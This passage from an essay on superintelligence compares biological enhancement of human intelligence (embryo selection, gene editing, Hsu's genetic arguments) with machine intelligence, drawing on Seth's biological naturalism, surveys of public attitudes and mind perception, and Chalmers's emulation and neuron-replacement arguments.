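In their table, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130. They expected the real gains to be smaller because the useful variation gradually runs out. They thought ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects over the next fifty years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

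A gain of 90 points would take an average embryo to six standard deviations above the mean, a level about one person in a billion reaches. This would take eight rounds, or four years, at 11.5 points a round. With the accuracy of today's scores, each round would add only 3.6 points, so the process would take 25 rounds, or more than twelve years, even if the gains never shrank. The child would then need another twenty years to grow up, so a laboratory that started in 2027 would produce its first adult in about 2060.

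No laboratory could start in 2027, though. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice but not reliably in humans. Without a large pool of donors, repeated selection would also cause inbreeding, and the children would be only distantly related to the people who raised them.

### Editing and interfaces

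Selection can only use DNA that the parents or donors already have, whereas editing could add something new. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited, targeting a single gene to make them resistant to HIV.

Raising intelligence would take many more edits. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Hsu (2014) very roughly estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in cognitive ability corresponds to about 40 genetic differences. On that estimate, each difference is worth less than 0.4 of an IQ point, so a gain of 5 points would take about 13 successful edits. Each edit also risks damaging something else.

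It's also hard to know which DNA differences to edit. DNA passes from parent to child in long stretches, so a difference that has no effect on the brain can predict IQ because it sits near one that does. That is good enough for choosing between embryos, which inherit both together, but editing only the one with no effect wouldn't change IQ.

A brain–computer interface would avoid genetics and could help adults. Bostrom doubted it would lead to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, he thought surgery carries serious health risks, eyes and ears already get information into the brain very well, and the brain probably has other limits once the information is there. He also thought nobody could download knowledge from one brain into another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

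Looking up a fact through an implant would be much like looking it up on a phone. An implant that let someone relate twelve variables at once, when people struggle with four, would be far more interesting, but it would have to take part in the thinking, which no existing device does.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu believes that human DNA as it exists today already contains the ingredients for minds far beyond any in history. He argues that some combination of them would produce a person as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human being. With round numbers, the argument is:

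1. Suppose that 10,000 places in our DNA affect intelligence, that each has a better and a worse version, and that the effects simply add up.
2. Chance then makes people differ, as it does when each of them tosses 10,000 coins. One standard deviation is an excess of about √10,000, or 100, better versions.
3. Von Neumann might have been six standard deviations above the average, with an excess of about 600.
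4. A person with the better version in all 10,000 places would be about 100 standard deviations above the average.

Nobody like that has ever lived, for the same reason that nobody has ever tossed 10,000 heads in a row.

The figure of 100 depends on both versions being equally common, but Hsu thinks the worse versions are mostly rare. In a second model, he supposes that an average person has 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 32. Removing all 1,000 would then raise that person by about 32 standard deviations, which is less than 100 but still five times von Neumann's distance from the average.

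The argument depends most on the effects adding up, and within the normal range they seem to. Identical twins' IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Ordinary siblings share half as much of their DNA, and their scores correlate at a little under 0.5, roughly what simple addition predicts. Breeders have also produced animals and plants with traits far outside the original range. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, while wild chickens lay about one a month. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for high or low oil content, the two strains' oil content differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations.

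These examples are good evidence that selection can go well past anything seen in nature. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so continuing the same kind of breeding won't produce one that lays three a day. Laying rates rose steadily until they reached this limit, which nobody could have found by comparing wild chickens.

Intelligence could have such a limit too. A spring stretches by the same amount for each small weight you add, but you can learn little from this about what a thousand weights would do to it. Hsu explains that interactions between genes matter little when we compare ordinary people because, if two rare gene versions each occur in one person in ten, only one in a hundred has both. But someone with 1,000 rare versions has almost half a million pairs of them. Removing every rare version would change all those pairs, so interactions too weak to notice when comparing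 two ordinary people could become very important.

An IQ 100 standard deviations above the average would also be 1,600, a number with even less meaning than Yampolskiy's 250. Hsu's calculation makes it plausible that people somewhat cleverer than von Neumann are biologically possible, but it is very weak evidence about anyone 30 or 100 standard deviations above the average.

### Why evolution has not made us cleverer

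In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that evolution hasn't made us more intelligent because improvements to the mind usually have drawbacks. Sometimes the drawback affects the same ability. Stimulant drugs help people who struggle to concentrate, but they can make people who already concentrate well do worse. In other cases, improving one ability harms another. A woman known as A.J. could remember nearly every day of her life since her teens, but the memories came involuntarily and exhausted her.

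Some of the constraints on the evolution of larger brains matter much less now. A mother's pelvis limits the size of a baby's head, and a much wider pelvis would make walking harder, but a surgeon can deliver the baby by caesarean section. A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body needs. Doubling that would take another 400 kilocalories a day, which might have starved a hunter-gatherer in a bad year but is only the amount in about four bananas.

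Signal speed is a harder limit. A brain twice as wide would have eight times the volume, and signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. In insulated nerve fibres, speed is roughly proportional to thickness, so each long fibre would have to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, and would take up eight times as much space. The bigger brain would therefore have room for many more cells, but not for more long connections between them. It might have to think more slowly or have its parts work more separately.

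Hsu's view of rare genetic differences suggests another reason why people aren't cleverer. Mutations keep appearing, most of those with any effect are slightly harmful, and natural selection removes them slowly. If most genetic differences in intelligence are of this kind, removing harmful mutations, which Bostrom compares to spell-checking, could make people much more intelligent and might have few drawbacks. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* supports this view, noting that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease. If Hills and Hertwig's trade-offs are more important, each gain would make something else worse. Both could be true, since correcting errors might have few drawbacks at first and trade-offs might matter more once few errors were left.

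### The most gifted people as a test

Even if one of these methods produced people who scored far higher than anyone alive, those people would be beyond our understanding only if they could grasp things the rest of us couldn't learn. The most gifted people in history are the closest thing to a test of this.

Von Neumann astonished people who were themselves famous for their intelligence. Hsu quotes the Nobel-winning physicist Enrico Fermi telling his former student Herb Anderson that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than Anderson. Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on early computers, once asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began. Von Neumann immediately began reciting the first chapter and continued for ten or fifteen minutes, until Goldstine stopped him. These stories are about speed and memory. Von Neumann also had ideas that hardly anyone else could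 have had, but students around the world now learn his game theory, many in their first year of economics.

Srinivasa Ramanujan is a more difficult case. He taught himself mathematics in India and filled notebooks with several thousand results, nearly all without proofs. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, could not see how he had found some of them. In his last letter to Hardy, in 1920, Ramanujan described what he called mock theta functions. Mathematicians had no general theory of them until Sander Zwegers supplied one in 2002, but they did learn to understand what Ramanujan had found, and they now use it in later research.

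When experts cannot follow a brilliant person's work, the work may be wrong. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published about 500 pages claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, but most specialists could not follow the argument. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two specialists who had studied the papers closely, reported a gap that they believed was fatal to the proof. Mochizuki says they misunderstood him.

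There is no good example of a person who had a correct idea that nobody else could learn. This counts against the view that a few more standard deviations of intelligence would produce ideas the rest of us could not learn even in principle, but the test has two weaknesses.

First, the people who learn from geniuses are usually very able themselves. The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists for a book published in 1952, and according to Hsu their median scores were around four standard deviations above the average. If von Neumann was six above, he was only about two ahead of his best readers. Hsu also mentions evidence that students below a certain score don't master university physics or mathematics. That evidence comes from courses lasting only a few years, but it suggests that a large enough difference in ability could become a practical barrier to understanding.

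Second, we know about geniuses mainly because other people came to understand their work. Someone with an idea that nobody could follow, and no way to show its value, would probably have seemed confused to her neighbours. Ramanujan could have been overlooked too, even though anyone could check many of his formulas by calculation. By most accounts, two other Cambridge mathematicians sent his papers back before Hardy read them.

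Large differences in test scores can also arise without any gap in understanding. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, in some cases by the equivalent of 30 points, which is the gap between an average person today and someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent. James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the effect, thought people in 1900 had less practice with abstractions and hypothetical questions, and denied that they were mentally deficient. Most of them could presumably have learned what we learn if they had gone to our schools.

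Hsu's account of genetics gives another reason to doubt that selection would produce a new kind of understanding. He describes an organism as a combination of complicated "gadgets", and thinks people differ mostly in how these gadgets are combined, not in which ones they have. Selecting among human embryos would then give a child a better arrangement of the parts everyone has. This might be enough if understanding depends only on capacity. But if a new kind of understanding requires a new part, as some psychologists believe it did when our ancestors diverged from other apes, breeders could select from existing human DNA for a thousand generations without finding it. Someone would have to design the new part and edit it in, or wait for a mutation.

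## Why the biological route is easier to accept

Many people who call a superhuman machine impossible find it fairly easy to imagine a person who thinks far better than people always have, though nobody has yet produced one by breeding or gene editing. If they have good reasons for treating the two differently, their objection to the singularity might still hold, but only against machines.

### Believing in enhancement and approving of it

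A person can believe that genetic enhancement would work and oppose it for that reason. Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018) reports a survey of 2,537 American adults, of whom 72 per cent thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth. Only 19 per cent thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent this way, and 80 per cent said this would take technology too far.

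People are more accepting of choosing an embryo than of editing one. Dutchen (2024), in *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, reports that about a third of American adults approved of screening embryos for traits unrelated to disease. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked 6,823 Americans about one of three services each:

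| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% |
| Courses for the SAT, a college admissions test | 76% | 69% |

For the last column, participants had to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. Those asked about the genetic services also had to assume that these were safe and that they were already using IVF.

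What people say they want to know can also differ from what they would do with the knowledge. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes a 2026 study led by Edmond Awad. Of 735 Americans, 79 per cent were willing to test embryos for heart disease and 65 per cent for low IQ. Another 732 chose between pairs of embryos after seeing information about them. They were 40 percentage points less likely to choose an embryo with a raised chance of heart disease, and 32 points less likely to choose one with a raised chance of low IQ.

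Approval can change quickly, too. Meyer and colleagues mention a 1969 poll in which most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, the same pollsters found that over 60 per cent supported it.

None of these surveys measured whether people believe that enhancement can produce a superior mind. Meyer and colleagues told participants how well each service would work. The surveys also didn't compare enhanced people with machines, so they don't show how many people find the biological route more believable. But they do show why low approval is poor evidence of disbelief, since someone who says that a technology goes too far usually isn't denying that it could work.

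### Evolution and small steps

One good reason to take the biological route seriously is that biology has already done something similar. A few million years ago our ancestors had minds much more like a chimpanzee's than like ours, and evolution turned those minds into ones that can do mathematics. We can know that living tissue can change this much without having a theory of intelligence.

This is strong evidence that one kind of brain can far surpass another. It is weaker evidence that a further jump is possible, since Deutsch could reply that the jump to explaining things happens only once. It also gives us no reason to rule out machines. Chalmers uses the same history to argue that people will be able to build intelligent machines.

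The biological change would also be gradual. Parents who choose an embryo still have a baby, who learns to talk from them like any other child. If each generation were slightly cleverer than the last, nobody would ever meet someone who seemed to belong to another species. It is much harder to feel kinship with a building full of computers.

But small steps can add up to an enormous difference. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is about 250,000 generations at 25 years each. Every mother in the line from that ancestor to us could presumably understand her own children, but the earliest couldn't have understood long division. A shared language doesn't prevent such a gap either, since Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds speak the same language as physicists but will never understand relativity.

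Machines also share more with us than they used to. Language models learned from human writing, so they can discuss bicycles in ordinary English, although they have never ridden one. A computer simulation of a particular person's brain would even seem to remember riding one.

### Seth's biological naturalism

An enhanced person would presumably be conscious and understand things as we do, whereas a machine might produce the right answers without being conscious or understanding anything. John Searle defended a version of this contrast, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently made a more detailed case for it.

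In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Computational functionalists disagree, because they think the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out.

He begins by noting that we can separate a computer's software from its hardware, because a program gives the same result on any working computer. Nobody has found a similar dividing line in a brain. For example, some neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that carry signals between neurons also seem to protect the cells from a build-up of harmful chemicals.

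Seth also argues from energy use. Keeping software separate from hardware takes power, because a computer must constantly correct small errors so that every 1 remains a 1. Brains use very little power for what they do. He concludes that if brains compute at all, they probably do what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls *mortal computation*, which depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware does.

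The positive part of Seth's case is about staying alive. Living cells continually rebuild themselves, which computers don't do. He says the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks moods and emotions are how this regulation feels, and that all our other experiences may rest on a basic feeling of being alive.

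These are reasons to doubt that a computer could be conscious, but Seth doesn't claim to have proved that it couldn't. He told Nautilus that he might be wrong about simulated brains. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

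Even if Seth is right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that people and machines differ in what they can do. He defines intelligence as what a system can do and consciousness as what it is like to be it, and he thinks the two are plausibly independent. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player does beat people at chess. Seth says a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is about doing things.

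### How people decide what has a mind

Our ordinary sense of what has a mind may also make us favour biology. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of 13 characters on a single question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

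The researchers covered 18 mental capacities in this way and found that two dimensions explained almost all the variation in the ratings. The first, which they called *Experience*, included hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness, and explained 88 per cent. The second, *Agency*, included memory, planning, communication and thought, and explained 8 per cent. The robot was rated as having some Agency and very little Experience.

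If people judge minds mostly by Experience, they won't see much of a mind in a machine, however well it plans, but they would see a full mind in an enhanced person from birth. Yet the capacities that would let a mind outthink us belong mainly to Agency. People can also accept a mind with a great deal of Agency and little Experience, which is how the respondents rated God. Christianity was their most common religion, and many Christians hold that God's mind is beyond human understanding. Anyone who believes this already accepts that such a mind is possible, though God isn't a mind that anybody could build.

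The two dimensions are also related to how people think they should treat something. Gray and colleagues found that reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its Experience (0.85) than with its Agency (0.26), while judgements that it deserved punishment correlated more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, a later study, compares newer AI systems with other entities using the same division between planning and feeling.

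Surveys about AI minds often ask only whether AI can feel. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a May 2024 survey in which 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers forecast whether and when AI systems would have subjective experience. Whether they have it matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but someone could answer "never" and still expect machines to do better science than any human.

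First impressions can also lead us to see minds where there are none. Seth points out that people more readily attribute emotions to things with faces, and that fluent language tempts them to think a chatbot is conscious. Since our impressions can be wrong in this way, our failure to see a mind in a rack of computers isn't much evidence that there is none.

### What the concession gives away

Suppose a critic of the singularity accepts that a heavily enhanced person could have ideas that nobody else could ever learn. The critic has then given up the claim that no mind beyond human understanding is possible, because that claim covers every kind of mind, including an enhanced human one.

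This also undermines the conclusion that a singularity is impossible, because Vinge counted biological improvement among the ways one could happen. The critic can still say that *machines* will never cause one, but that needs a separate argument. That argument can't rely on the claim that human understanding is already universal, or that human intelligence is close to the highest possible, since the enhanced person would be a counterexample to both.

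Chalmers measures everything against the intelligence of present-day humans. He does this because an enhanced person could still be called human, and whatever she understood would then be within human understanding. Without a fixed standard, no improvement in people, however large, could count as exceeding the human level. Having human parents also wouldn't make her ideas any easier for other people to understand.

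The critic could instead say that enhanced people would be quicker and better informed than us but never beyond our understanding. This view is consistent, but it treats enhanced people and machines alike, because it denies that either could have minds beyond our understanding.

### Emulating an enhanced brain

A critic who wants to rule out only machines has to answer what Chalmers calls the emulation argument:

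1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a war or a ban gets in the way.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and every organ other than the brain seems to be one. He supports premise 2 by arguing that computers can in principle simulate even the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and by pointing to steady progress in understanding living things. The emulation only has to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Premise 3 follows because he measures intelligence entirely by what a system does.

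"Before long" is the most doubtful part, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs or when a computer could simulate it. But a delay wouldn't show that superhuman machines are *impossible*.

The argument applies to enhanced brains as well as ordinary ones. Suppose an enhanced woman designs drugs by a method that no one else can learn. If her brain is a machine that a computer can emulate, the emulation could design the same drugs by the same method. Anyone who accepts that such a woman is possible must therefore accept that such a computer is possible, or explain why a computer could not emulate her brain.

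Some people deny premise 1 because they think a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for one this strong. This kind of dualism would also count against biological enhancement, because if the nonphysical mind does the difficult thinking, we have no obvious reason to expect a change in someone's DNA to improve that thinking.

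Others deny premise 2. Seth lists processes that a digital computer can only approximate, including continuous electrical fields, random events and chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. An emulation of the enhanced woman would soon say and do different things from her, but it would only have to be as good as she is at designing drugs. Her own brain never does exactly the same thing twice, and she can still work after two cups of coffee or with a slight fever, both of which alter its chemistry. An ability that survives those changes probably doesn't require an exact copy of her brain.

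People who follow Searle usually object to premise 3, because they think a simulated brain would have no understanding or experience. Even if they are right, the drugs would still work. Chalmers notes that systems producing apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. As with the Chinese room, refusing to call such a system a mind wouldn't help anyone understand what it did.

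### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also thinks that the emulation would be conscious. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended this with a thought experiment about replacing neurons by silicon chips, and he returned to it in *Mind Uploading* (2014). The argument goes like this:

1. Surgeons replace one of a man's neurons with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They continue until no neurons are left.
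2. At every stage, the man behaves as he would have done without the surgery. He still says that he is conscious.
3. His consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout.
4. It wouldn't vanish suddenly, because then a single tiny part would make the difference between a full mental life and none at all.
5. It wouldn't fade, because then he would at some point be badly wrong about his own experience. He might see a tomato in shades of grey while sincerely insisting that it looked bright red.
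6. So his consciousness remains throughout, and the man with a silicon brain is conscious.

If this is right, gradual change doesn't favour biology over machines. The man has the same friends and the same childhood memories after each operation, and he ends up with no biological neurons. Chalmers predicts that people would soon stop doubting the consciousness of friends and relatives who were partway through the process.

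Step 5 is open to question. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it has to prove. If consciousness depends on living neurons, it would change as they disappeared, and a person's experience can change without the person noticing. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen replies partly by suggesting that consciousness is vague, like baldness. A man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. These objections are reasonable, and the thought experiment doesn't settle whether a silicon brain would be conscious.

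But neither objection supports the view that only a biological mind could outthink us, because both allow that the man behaves exactly as before. If he was the best drug designer in the world, he still is, even if his experience of seeing a tomato has changed.

Such a critic should object to step 1. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts would inevitably work differently from neurons, which also respond to the body's chemistry and to electrical fields around them. Rosa Cao, whose example of nitric oxide Seth borrows, adds that evolution has tied the brain's functions so closely to its materials that silicon probably couldn't replace those materials. If they are right, the man's behaviour would change during the surgery, and he might lose his gift for designing drugs.

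That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to replace a brain one cell at a time, but less of one for someone who only wants the drugs, because a machine can do a job well without copying how a brain does it. For example, aeroplanes fly without feathers, and AlphaZero plays chess without imitating a grandmaster's neurons.

### What a machine would have to lack

A person who accepts superhuman people but not superhuman machines has to hold four things together:

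1. Brains contain something without which no system could exceed our understanding.
2. No computer can compute it, or do the same job in another way.
3. Nobody can build it into an artificial device of some other kind.
4. Doctors or geneticists can nevertheless give people more of it, or a better version.

Seth considers something close to the first two. He suggests that some forms of intelligence might depend on patterns of activity that only biological systems can have, and that silicon might always fail to reproduce what those patterns do. The biologist Michael Levin has argued that living material gives access to mental abilities that other materials can't provide. This is possible, but Seth presents it as more provocative than the rest of his paper, and he doesn't name an ability that computers could never have as a result. The idea would be much more convincing if someone could name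 an intellectual task that people can do and that machines get no better at, year after year. Conversation once looked like such a task, but machines have since improved at it.

Penrose's view would also supply the first two but not the third, because engineers might build a device that uses the same physical processes as a brain.

The third claim is hard to defend on any view that treats brains as physical things. Seth mentions researchers who connect living neurons to ordinary computer equipment. If understanding requires living cells, engineers could try growing as many as they liked in a laboratory, without a skull to limit the number. It isn't clear whether the result would be a machine or an animal. Similarly, Chalmers counts a person with cognitive implants as an artificial system, although most people would call her human. A critic could save the claim about machines by calling the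 laboratory-grown system an animal, but people would be no better able to follow its thoughts.

The fourth claim makes the other three harder to believe. If people understand the special ingredient well enough to improve it, they may also learn how to build it. Embryo selection could perhaps improve it without that understanding, as farmers improved chickens without knowing any genetics. This seems the most defensible form of the asymmetry, but it assumes that an ingredient nobody has identified exists, and that breeders could increase it even though engineers could never copy it.

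### The advantages of machines

The biological route is easier to accept because living minds are familiar, but most practical considerations favour the machine route. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on the energy a body gets from food, while a machine can fill a building. Seth is right, though, that brains do far more with each watt, so a machine's higher power use doesn't imply a greater mind.

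Machines are also much easier to copy. Because software is separate from hardware, a separation that Seth sees as a reason to doubt that computers are conscious, one computer can pass everything it has learned to another. If an enhanced person needs ten years to master a field, a thousand such people need 10,000 person-years of study, whereas a program has to master it only once. When an enhanced person dies, most of what she knew is lost unless she taught it to someone.

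Trial and error is also faster for an engineer than for a geneticist, who has to wait about twenty years to see how an adult with a new combination of genes thinks. An engineer who can test a new design every month can try 240 in that time, and can discard the failures without harming a child.

Chalmers thinks biological tissue will limit how fast an enhanced brain can run, and the brain's basic architecture may limit what it can think. So he expects that enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best an early stage of an intelligence explosion. People who wanted to keep up with the machines would probably have to give up that core entirely, by replacing it gradually or by having a computer copy their brains.

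Many people wouldn't want to upload themselves, and they might be right. Chalmers imagines a computer copying the brain of a man called Dave without damaging it. Afterwards there are two of them, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that BioDave is the original and DigiDave only a copy. If so, a procedure that destroyed the brain while copying it might kill Dave. Chalmers says he is unsure whether Dave would survive, and he would hesitate before trying the procedure himself. But DigiDave might still outthink everyone, even if he isn't Dave.

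Another advantage of machines is that they have already surpassed people in some fields. They beat everyone at chess, and they have persuaded people better than champion debaters did. By contrast, the best independently tested method of choosing among ten embryos would add fewer than four IQ points on average. People who find the biological route more believable are reasonably trusting a process that has already produced human minds, but machines have so far gone further beyond the human range.
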